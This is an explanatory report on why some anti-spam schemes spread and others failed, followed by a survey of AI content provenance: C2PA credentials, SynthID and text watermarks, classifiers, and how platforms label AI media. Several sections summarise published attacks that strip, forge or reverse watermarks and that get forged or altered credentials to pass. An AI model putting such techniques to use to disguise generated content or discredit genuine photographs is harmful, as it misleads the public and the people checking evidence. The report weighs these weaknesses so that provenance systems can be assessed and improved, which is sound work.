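Challenge-response failed even though it met a real need, helped its first user at once and had free software. Thaler and Aboba look for a gain "at each organization where a change is required", but this test leaves out the harm to strangers who received the queries, because they had changed nothing. Harm to outsiders doesn't always stop a scheme from spreading. Thaler and Aboba also discuss NAT, which lets many devices share one internet address. It broke some applications but still spread. The difference may be that strangers could punish challenge-response by reporting its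 queries as spam. Levine's church list had no comparable way to punish Yahoo for its DMARC policy. If that is right, a scheme can survive errors that harm people with no power over whoever deploys it, so its survival doesn't show that those errors are acceptable.

Thaler and Aboba's list doesn't include tolerance of errors, except as a small part of good design. None of their eight cases was mainly a system for rejecting other people's messages, so the harm from rejecting a legitimate message hardly came up. That harm could count as a deployment cost, which they do include, but in email it was large enough to need its own column.

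Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, put the problem of early adoption into a formula. A user adopts a technology when its benefit exceeds its cost, and the benefit grows with the share x of users who have already adopted it:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit once everyone has adopted. If M is 3 and adoption costs 1, in the same invented units, the benefit reaches the cost only when 9% of users have joined. Beyond that point others join voluntarily, but before it nobody joins, even though everyone would be better off if they all did.

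Verifying senders is harder. To get the full benefit, a receiver has to reject all unsigned mail, which cuts off everyone who hasn't adopted signing. Suppose losing contact with everyone would do 3 units of harm, and this harm shrinks in proportion as people adopt. The tipping point then rises from 9% to about 53%.

A public record such as ADSP's avoids most of that problem, because receivers can reject unsigned mail from domains that publish a record and accept it from the rest. But this depends on senders knowing whether they sign all their mail, and large companies often didn't know.

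Ozment and Schechter also list ways to get past the tipping point: mandates for everyone, mandates for some, bundling with something useful, adoption inside one large organisation, coordination and subsidies. DMARC's founders coordinated, its reports were useful in themselves, and in 2024 Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use it. In Ozment and Schechter's example of a partial mandate, credit card companies made online merchants use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, but by 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, against 40 million .com domains. A mandate from Gmail reaches further because nearly every business emails Gmail users.

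Their main forecast was wrong. They expected subsidies, government mandates and bundling to bring wide adoption of DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS records, among those who would benefit. Its use is still low twenty years later. They had also hoped DKIM would help DNSSEC spread, but DKIM spread without it.

The theories suggest that incremental deployment is close to necessary, provided that some early adopters can benefit before everyone else adopts. They support aligned incentives more strongly, but the incentive has to be to act on a scheme's results, not just to back it, since Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo all backed schemes that failed. Tolerance of errors has the least published support, and the email cases are the main evidence for it.

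### How good was the checklist?

The objections on the mock rejection form, *Why Your Anti-Spam Solution Won't Work*, match the failures well. "Spammers can easily use it to harvest email addresses" was the FTC's main reason for rejecting the registry. "Ease of searching tiny alphanumeric address space of all email addresses" describes how attackers could test guesses against Blue Security's hashed list. "Armies of worm riddled broadband-connected Windows boxes" describes the problem in Laurie and Clayton's second calculation. "Joe jobs", spam sent in an innocent person's name, explain why challenge-response queries went to strangers. "Incompatibility with open source or open source licenses" was the Apache Software Foundation's complaint about Sender ID.

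Blue Frog, for which critics filled in "vigilante", also failed to win support from anti-spam organisations. Levine's *Abusive Anti-Anti-Spam Scheme a Dreadful Strategy* reported that the founders had asked every such organisation for sponsorship before the launch and that all had refused.

But a fair critic could have ticked plenty of boxes against the successes too:

- Bayesian filters do involve an "eternal arms race", do nothing about "bandwidth costs that are unaffected by client filtering", and sometimes lose a message from a customer or an employer.
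- The anonymous people behind the SPEWS blocklist could harm a business that had done nothing wrong, as "Anyone could anonymously destroy anyone else's career or business" warned. "Why should we have to trust you and your servers?" is still a good question to ask Google about reputation.
- SPF and DKIM are open to "dishonesty on the part of spammers themselves", who authenticate their own mail.
- "Mailing lists and other legitimate email uses would be affected" is truer of DMARC than of almost anything else that anyone proposed, yet large providers now require bulk senders to use DMARC.

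These objections were true but not fatal because they concern how much good a scheme would do or whom it would hurt. A scheme that stops only some spam and annoys mailing lists can still be worth running for its provider. The fatal boxes give reasons nobody would start using a scheme, such as "Requires immediate total cooperation from everybody at once" or "Users of email will not put up with it". The harvesting box is also fatal, because people won't join a list that makes their spam worse.

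Even the form's item "Countermeasures must work if phased in gradually" would not have caught every failure, because ADSP and Goodmail could both be phased in gradually. Goodmail failed because free alternatives had become good enough, and the form had no box for that. Such a box couldn't have applied to most of the ideas people mocked in 2003, because the free alternatives didn't exist yet.

### Other explanations

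The features in the table may matter less than who controlled the mailboxes. As mail became concentrated in a few companies, a scheme they liked could spread whatever its other merits. That would explain why DMARC succeeded within a few years of ADSP's failure, and it accounts for much of what happened after 2012. It explains the earlier years less well. Yahoo, AOL and Microsoft were already huge when they supported Goodmail and Sender ID, yet both schemes failed, and individual users were running Bayesian filters before any large provider offered one. Large providers seem to have been able to make a scheme succeed only if it had other advantages.

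Some of the credit may belong to people who attacked the supply of spam. According to Kaspersky, a Russian security company, spam made up 82.2% of email in 2010, 80.3% in 2011 and 72.1% in 2012. That is 462, 408 and 258 spam messages for every 100 other emails. In 2010 and 2011, authorities and companies shut down botnet control servers and the affiliate programmes that paid spammers to sell pills, but the big fall came in 2012. Spammers may have taken time to give up, or the shutdowns may have mattered less than they seemed to at the time.

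Kaspersky (2013) credited the fall in spam mainly to better protection, with filters on nearly every email system and more providers insisting on DKIM, and partly to cheap advertising on legal platforms. Kaspersky sells filters, so it has a commercial interest in ranking protection first. The advertising explanation would mean that some spam moved instead of disappearing, a possibility also raised by Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). The same article gives direct evidence that blocklists had some effect. Researchers in one study tried to send 345 million spam messages, and three-quarters were blocked once the server was on a blocklist.

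Payment was another weak point. Researchers who made more than 100 purchases from sites advertised in spam found that a few banks processed payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software on offer. Stefan Savage, who led the study, argued in Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam* that plugging a technical hole doesn't stop spammers if it has "very little business impact on the bad guys." Cutting off payment lowers the profit from each response, which no filter does. But it works only on spammers who sell things, because fraudsters who want passwords don't need merchant accounts.

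The last rival explanation, that people lowered their definition of success, is partly true. Gates promised an end to spam, while SPF, DKIM and DMARC ended up verifying the names of senders, and counting a smaller job as success does favour schemes whose promoters settled for less. But lowering the goal wasn't enough by itself. Hashcash was reduced to earning a small credit in SpamAssassin's scoring, and it still fell out of use. Thaler and Aboba also recommend narrowing a protocol's purpose to the area where it can most easily succeed. They count ARP, which links two kinds of network address, as a success even though people use it for less than its designers intended.

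### How much spam is left

Every scheme in the table failed by Gates's standard. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* put spam at 44.99% of the world's email that year, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024, and the share reached 52.87% in November. Kaspersky's count can include scams, phishing and malicious software as well as unwanted advertising (Kaspersky, 2026). The figures come from its own customers' systems, so another company's would differ.

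At 45% of email, spam amounts to about 82 messages for every 100 others, down from 462 in 2010. The volume of spam probably fell by less, because companies now send far more receipts, alerts and newsletters, which also reduces spam's share.

Much of the remaining spam has a verified sender. Kaspersky describes fraudsters who create a survey in Google Forms, put their pitch in the description and enter the victim's address as the respondent's. Google's own servers then send the victim a confirmation, which looks authentic to most spam filters because it really does come from Google. Other attackers buy new domain names. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* counted nearly 20 million domains used in attacks and found that malicious registrations had risen 149% in a year. Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), which tested eleven email security products,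 named "authenticated or plausible sender infrastructure" among the reasons recent phishing was hard to block.

### How far to trust the table

Twelve schemes are a small sample, and they aren't independent. DMARC is built on SPF and DKIM, domain reputation depends on both, and Goodmail failed partly because reputation worked. The five successes may come from only two ideas, learning from sorted mail and attaching a history to a verified name. The sample also leaves out ideas that failed so quickly that nobody wrote about them.

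The main worry is that the columns were chosen and scored after the results were known, and a few of the scores could have gone the other way. Luck is a smaller worry. If the six yes-or-no columns were filled in by coin toss, fewer than one table in 200 would have a set of columns that separated the five successes from the seven failures this neatly. The most doubtful score is ADSP's "no" for tolerating errors, because ADSP had milder settings than "discardable", much as DMARC has "none". Changing that score to "partly" would give ADSP all three features that seemed to mark the successes. It would then differ from DMARC in that DMARC had receivers ready to act from the start and sent reports to domain owners.

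## How does AI content provenance work, and where does it fail?

SPF, DKIM and DMARC let a receiver check which domain an email came from. Three methods can help determine where an image, a recording or a piece of text came from. Software can attach signed metadata describing the item's origin to the file. An AI company can hide a watermark, a machine-readable signal, in its models' output. A classifier, a program trained on examples, can guess the origin from the content alone.

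### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The public name for the metadata is Content Credentials.

Suppose a press photographer's camera supports the standard. When it takes a picture, its software writes statements that might give the camera's model, the time, and the fact that the picture came from a lens. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, calls these statements assertions. The software also hashes the image data and stores the hash as another assertion, which ties the statements to this one picture. It then wraps the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which the camera saves inside the image file.

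A checker, such as a web page that accepts uploads, hashes the picture again, compares the result with the stored hash and verifies the signature. It also has to decide whether to trust the key's owner. The manifest therefore includes a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular camera maker, for example, and the checker looks for that authority on a list of trusted ones. C2PA (2025) describes a second list, of services that confirm when a signature was made.

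What the checker shows after an edit depends on the editing software. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest recording the crop, and the checker shows both steps. If the program doesn't support the standard but leaves the old manifest in place, the hash no longer matches and the checker reports an invalid credential, even if the only change was harmless compression. Very often the manifest disappears. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove it, and the checker then can't distinguish the file from one that never had a manifest.

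A valid credential proves that the holder of a trusted key signed those assertions about that file. It doesn't prove that the assertions are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses, or that the picture isn't misleading. For example, a camera pointed at a printed fake would correctly record that it had taken a photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, similarly says that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

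### Faults in the credentials

Some credentials contain false information about more than the scene shown. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examined the C2PA specifications and several checkers and concluded that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon camera, the Z6 III, could be made to sign an AI image. In November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, which signals that its key should no longer be trusted. Months later, Adobe's checker still reported the image's signature as valid, while another approved checker reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, to protect users' privacy.

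Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature. The phone had left the location outside the signed part of the file so that people could delete it before sharing a picture. An attacker can also swap one time stamp for another, because nothing in the signed data refers to them. Credentials also expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

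Most of these faults look repairable, though no change to the specification will help a picture that has lost its manifest. C2PA could make the revocation check compulsory and have the signature cover the time stamp. Young and colleagues say that an earlier version of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that the April 2026 version addressed none of their concerns. Protecting the keys inside cameras is harder. They think an ordinary offline camera can't give high-confidence results unless its maker adds a secure enclave, an isolated part of the chip that protects the key.

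### Watermarks in images

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the metadata doesn't. The most widely used is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes how Google trained two neural networks together, an encoder, which makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and a decoder, which scores any picture for the presence of those changes. During training, random edits to the pictures between the two steps pushed the networks towards changes that survive editing. Google also limited how visible the changes could be.

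The decoder outputs a score, so Google has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked pictures but also wrongly flags more photographs. The mark can also include a payload, a short message identifying the model or customer. Making the mark survive heavier alteration or carry a longer payload makes it easier to see. Google leaves some pictures unmarked, such as logos in flat colours, because it can't hide a mark in them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*).

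Gowal and colleagues tested the version that Google supplies to partners on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of edit, including compression, cropping, rotation and colour filters. They set the threshold so that the detector would mistakenly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, even under the harshest edits.

| Edits | SynthID | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Random strength | 99.98% detected | 90.62% |
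| Harshest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several at once, harshest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Google chose the edits and had trained the system to withstand that kind of edit, so the comparison probably overstates the system's robustness. The results are still very good for ordinary handling.

*MarkNull* (2026) reports several attempts to remove the SynthID mark from 20 pictures made by one of Google's image generators. The mark withstood one attack and failed badly against the more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that removal is possible. Editing with AI can also weaken a mark when nobody is trying to remove it, because the AI may redraw much of the picture. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends testing any hidden signal against such editing, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, warns against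 treating survival under compression and under redrawing as the same property.

Forging a mark may be worse than removing one. The same review cites an audit of marks used with one family of image generators, which found that a single marked picture could be enough for an attacker to imitate the mark without the secret key. Someone who could do that with SynthID could make a genuine photograph of a crime look AI-made. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack. It doesn't require forgery, because a real photograph retouched with an AI tool may carry a genuine AI mark. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a compact fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a mark only if the picture also matches a fingerprint. That would make forgery harder, but the company would need more storage and get more false matches as the collection grew.

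### Watermarks in text

Signed metadata is little use for most text. An Office document or a PDF can hold a manifest, but a paragraph pasted into an email has no place for one.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A text watermark changes how the software makes that pick. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme in which the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, then makes the green ones slightly more likely.

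Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about half the time, so 200 tokens of human writing should contain about 100, and only about 1% of such passages will contain 117 or more. If the marked model picks green 65% of the time, its 200 tokens will contain about 130. Only about one in 75,000 human passages of that length would contain that many. But in a passage of 20 tokens, 65% is 13 green tokens, and 13% of human passages that short would contain at least 13, so a single sentence gives a detector little evidence.

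SynthID's watermark for text is unrelated to the one for images. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes the text watermark's three parts: a random seed generator, a method for picking tokens and a scoring function. A key and the preceding few tokens determine a set of scores for each candidate token. The software draws several candidates in the normal way and picks one through a knockout tournament in which higher scores tend to win. The detector uses the same key to recalculate the scores for a passage and tests whether they are higher than chance would explain.

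Claude, a family of language models made by the AI company Anthropic, uses a version of this method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather, which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The key determines such choices, which would otherwise be made at random. There is no choice to make after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", because only "Mathematica" is right. Factual passages, mathematics and computer code therefore carry weaker marks. So does a human essay that Claude has only proofread, since nearly all the words are the author's.

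A positive result means Claude was probably involved, but the detector can't distinguish a passage Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the passage, because another company's model would use a different key.

In OpenAI's tests of its text watermark, textGrain, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with the false-positive rate set at 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). It did substantially worse on mathematics. Anthropic expects that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", but in OpenAI's tests a fairly modest edit, changing a quarter of the words, cut detection to 17%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations,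 which seems fair.

### The one percent that wasn't

In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten text and image watermarks on unmarked content, each with 1,000 different keys and an advertised false-positive rate of 1%.

The advertised false positive rate is often an average over all the keys a company might have chosen. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a company that picks one of the bad keys and uses it for everything will flag a tenth of human writing for as long as it keeps that key. Bad keys arise because people use the same word pairs over and over. If a key happens to make many common pairs green, ordinary prose will look watermarked.

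With Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, about 10% of keys had an actual false-positive rate above 1.5% on ordinary web text. textGrain did better, with an average rate of 1% and 4.5% of keys above 1.5% on the worst collection of texts.

SynthID's text detector fared much worse, for a different reason. It has no formula for its threshold, so its operator has to set one by running the detector on a sample of human writing. Dao and colleagues used web text, and the threshold worked well on other web text. But on human-written Python code, each of the 1,000 keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of the samples, and the average key flagged over a third.

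Dao and colleagues don't know exactly which detectors Google and Anthropic run or how they set their thresholds, and they had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from its technical report. An operator could also set a separate threshold for code, but it would have to anticipate every other kind of text too. Dao and colleagues instead propose requiring far stronger evidence, by running a detector advertised at a 1% false-positive rate with a threshold of 0.0025%. No key's false-positive rate then exceeded 1.5%. On passages of about 1,000 tokens, textGrain still detected 99.9% of marked text, while GaussMark's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 89.4%. The loss in detection is larger on short passages, and the remedy doesn't work for the SynthID detector because it has no formula to apply the remedy to.

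### Limits that engineering may not remove

Better engineering will probably reduce these error rates, but theoretical results suggest that no watermark can survive a determined attacker. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without significantly damaging the content's quality, and proves that no such watermark exists under certain assumptions. Roughly, the attacker must be able to judge whether an altered version is still good and to make changes that usually keep it good. Zhang and colleagues expect those assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) adds that if more than half of the bits that encode a mark are effectively randomised, no watermark can both survive and avoid flagging unmarked content.

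The proofs concern an attacker who is willing to make an effort, but most people who repost a picture don't try to remove its watermark. A watermark that survives compression and cropping therefore identifies many pictures that nobody tried to disguise. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult.

Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, found that a text watermark that survives editing is easy to misuse, because someone can change a few words of a harmless answer into something vile and the text will still carry the AI company's mark. Signed metadata can't be misused that way, since any change breaks the signature, but anyone can delete the metadata. Puccetti recommends using both methods, but notes that an attacker can delete the signature and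 then alter the watermarked text.

Combining signed metadata with a watermark helps with accidental loss. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that signed metadata carries more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Young and colleagues propose putting an identifying number in the watermark so that a checker could fetch the missing manifest from a database. The two methods can also give different results. A sample result in OpenAI's documentation shows a trusted credential but no detectable SynthID mark on the same image.

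### Classifiers

A classifier needs no cooperation from whoever made the content, so it can judge an unmarked picture, which the other two methods can't. Its developers train a neural network on sorted AI-made and human-made items, much as Graham trained a filter on sorted mail. The classifier gives only a probability and no evidence about who made the item, and it may do badly on images from a new generator or on unusual kinds of photographs.

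*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) compared all three methods on the same 400 images. Half were made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X in late April 2026, and half were photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014.

| Method | AI images caught, of 200 | Photographs flagged, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | 0 | 0 |
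| SynthID watermark | 36 | 0 |
| Hive, a commercial classifier | 168 | 0 |
| Open classifier A | 169 | 38 |
| Open classifier B | 159 | 22 |
| Open classifier C | 19 | 0 |

X strips C2PA metadata from uploads, so there was none to find. SynthID's low figure is mostly due to timing. The first marked picture appeared on 25 April, while OpenAI was still introducing the watermark, and 36 of the 55 pictures posted from that day on had a detectable mark. Some of the other 19 may have been made earlier, or their marks may not have survived, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. None of the 200 photographs was flagged, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.8%. The photographs also predate the heavy automatic processing in today's phone cameras, which might cause more classifier errors.

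Ali compared rules for combining a watermark check with four classifiers. When one positive result was enough to flag an image, 28% of the photographs were flagged. Requiring two methods to agree cut that to 2% and still caught 91.5% of the AI images.

Classifiers are less accurate on pictures that people use to deceive. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated as evidence for false claims, along with 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten classifiers tested on these images were less accurate than they were, on average, across eight older tests. For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the classifiers gave the label "real". Many missed small edits to genuine photographs. Ordinary image processing also reduces accuracy. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six classifiers on generated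 images altered with 156 image-processing tools built from public sources. The most damaging tool for each classifier fooled it 25% to 100% of the time, depending on the classifier.

Text classifiers have a worse record. Dao and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy, and that early classifiers flagged essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated far more often than essays by native speakers. Newer ones do much better, but their makers measure false positives on a test collection, which is weak evidence of how often they misclassify other kinds of writing.

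### Models without marks

An AI company can mark everything that its own servers produce. It has much less control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. SynthID adds its image mark in a separate step after the picture is finished, and the software that picks tokens adds a text mark, so a person running the model on their own computer can leave either one out. Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that the usual text watermarks depend on the parameters staying secret.

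Several groups build the mark into the model itself. Stable Signature retrains the last part of an image generator so that its pictures contain a fixed signature, and GaussMark adds a little secret noise to a language model's parameters. Dao and colleagues say that users can't easily switch such marks off. But users can retrain a model they have downloaded, which Puccetti counts as an added difficulty for marking. People who want unmarked pictures can also use a model whose developer never added a mark. Many such models are already in circulation, and nobody can withdraw them.

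### What a missing mark means

Suppose half of all images are AI-made and half are photographs, and that 40% of the AI-made images carry a detectable mark while no photographs do. Out of 1,000 images, 200 have a mark and 800 don't. Those 800 are the 500 photographs and 300 AI-made images, so an unmarked image has a 37.5% chance of being AI-made, only a little lower than the 50% chance before checking.

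If 90% of AI images carried a mark, only 50 unmarked ones would remain beside the 500 photographs, and the chance that an unmarked image was AI-made would fall to about 9%. Coverage therefore matters more than small improvements in a detector that already works. Incomplete coverage is also why OpenAI's public checker draws no conclusion when it finds nothing. This uncertainty helps people caught on camera dismiss genuine recordings as AI-made, a tactic lawyers call the "liar's dividend". An empty result from a watermark checker doesn't refute them. A valid credential from the camera would help, but most genuine recordings don't have one.

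Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, at least for images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, checking the 500 photographs would produce 200 correct flags and, on average, 0.5 false ones. Text is riskier because the error rates are higher and few of the items being checked may be AI-written. If 50 of 1,000 short essays were written by a model with a watermark like OpenAI's, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 40 of them, along with 9 or 10 essays by honest students. If the students who used the model had each changed a quarter of the words, the detector would catch only 8 or 9 of the 50, and more than half of the flagged essays would be honest work.

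## Who checks and displays provenance marks, and what makes them do it?

A provenance mark reaches a viewer only if the maker of an AI model or camera adds it, editing software keeps it, and a platform or checking tool reads it and shows the result. By late 2026, the companies that add marks were doing much more than the ones that show them.

### Who adds the marks

The biggest AI generators now mark most of what they make. OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to images since 2024. It added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and on 5 October it announced marks for text in the EU. Google had marked 20 billion items when it added image checking to its Gemini app, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

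Apple uses SynthID, a hidden watermark, too. Every picture from its image generator carries it, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026). Apple also adds it to real photographs that people adjust with its AI tools (Apple, 2026).

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools on 21 September 2026. Fifteen had a machine-readable mark, and the two from Luma had only a visible logo. Six of the ten tools attached C2PA data that a public checker could verify. Meta AI, HappyHorse and Kling attached only ordinary metadata, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

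Cameras are further behind. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) also lists Sony, Nikon and Google's Pixel 10 phones. The first camcorder, a Sony, followed in 2025. The Japanese journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera, in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026), reported from a Tokyo conference that broadcasters already receive a growing number of signed photographs. Video is harder for them because newsrooms' specialised editing programs don't support the standard, though Adobe's Premiere does, and broadcasters' servers and encoders would also have to support it.

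Apple built its own system for real photographs, called Reference Image, which is an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The sensor signs the pixel data the moment it captures them, before the phone's software can alter them, and Apple's cloud servers then turn the data into a viewable picture. The file also holds one Apple time stamp from before the shot and one from after it, so the photograph must have been taken between those times. Nobody outside can tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. In *Apple Reference Image*, Apple (2026) criticised C2PA for attaching data after capture, which leaves a gap for tampering, and for sometimes tying a picture to a person or device.

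Sam Gregory runs WITNESS, a human rights organisation that began building similar tools about fifteen years ago because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. WITNESS pressed Apple to adopt the idea around 2016. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed the new mode but still had questions. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that someone could still photograph a screen, and that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. A second system also gives platforms another kind of proof to support.

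### Checking by hand

Google announced the SynthID Detector website in May 2025 and invited journalists and researchers to join a waiting list, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. It opened the site to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google's New-And-Improved Method For Verifying Synthetic Content* (2026), or a day earlier, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026).

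Anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or sound file. The site looks for watermarks from four companies: Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* names Apple as the next to join. For video and audio, the site shows which segments carry the mark. Google sets daily limits, bans bulk checking by software and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours.

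OpenAI's public tool, previewed in May 2026, checks for both C2PA data and SynthID. OpenAI says the tool accepts images, audio and PDFs but recognises only material from OpenAI's own products. The company also says developers can send it images and audio automatically, while anyone who wants to check text has to apply. Google has built checks into its Gemini app, search engine and Chrome browser, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) reports that Gemini also reads Content Credentials.

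These tools suit a journalist with one suspicious picture, though the journalist has to guess which company's tool to try. They can do little for the general public. Google counts about a million SynthID checks a day. Even if every check were of a different item, a year of checks would cover less than 0.4% of the 100 billion images and videos that Google had marked by May. Most viewers will learn where a picture came from only if the platform showing it checks automatically.

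### What platforms do with the marks

In May 2024, TikTok became the first platform to say it would read Content Credentials to label uploads, Fortune (2024) reported. That October, YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label for signed footage (PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024)), though very few videos carried it at first.

In an early test in October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to open.

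A test of one video can't show how often platforms label AI content, but larger tests followed. Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms that autumn and repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to four platforms, except where a platform didn't accept a file, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

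| Platform | Indicator, autumn 2025 | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | not given | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | only videos from its own tool | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | not given | about half | 5 of 8 |
| Pinterest | 55% | 67% | not tested |
| LinkedIn | not given | 67% | not tested |
| X | not tested | not tested | 7 of 17 |
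| All posts | 169 of 516 | not given | 36 of 59 |

Instagram's improvement looks real. Indicator had used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in September Instagram labelled all five files from those companies. That would be very unlikely if it were still labelling only one in seven. But Rijsbosch and colleagues posted everything from a single account over a short period, and Indicator had found that the device used for uploading affected the outcome.

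The labelling failures follow no obvious pattern. TikTok and YouTube failed to label OpenAI's files in September, although these contained both C2PA data and a SynthID watermark. YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March, according to *AI disclosure on social media*, in which IPTC, the news industry's standards body, describes Indicator's audit. Yet YouTube did label Luma's video, which had no machine-readable mark, probably because the platform also runs its own detection system.

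Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the metadata was gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect had survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label back into the downloaded file. So a clip saved from one platform and posted on another usually arrives without its credentials. Credentials can also be lost before the first upload. The Decoder found that right-clicking a Sora video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

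Platforms label ordinary posts less reliably than test uploads, perhaps because creators removed the marks or used a tool that adds none. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 recent posts from the four platforms, using search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and a few about AI itself. They checked a random 500 by hand for deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered images that a viewer could take for genuine. They found 43 among the posts from searches not about AI, and platforms had labelled 14 of these. With a sample that small, the true share labelled could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only fakes they could recognise, so they probably missed the most convincing ones.

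### Why platforms drop marks and hesitate to label

Platforms remove metadata mostly as a by-product of ordinary processing. A platform compresses each upload into several sizes, and the software that does this usually discards everything except the picture. That saves space and protects people who don't realise that a photograph can record where they took it. Because compression invalidates the credentials, a platform that wanted to keep them would have to add a signed record of the change it made. TikTok's downloads show that a large platform can sign files when users download them.

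Reading a mark before discarding it is much easier, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that nine platforms say they look for such signals. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data internally without displaying it to users.

A visible label can cost a platform money. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI, and platforms earn their income from engagement. Wrong labels also annoy the photographers and artists who receive them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal against a label. In an earlier guide to AI labels, Indicator thought platforms were accepting a low detection rate, which would cause them less trouble than wrong labels, since hardly anyone complains about a missing one.

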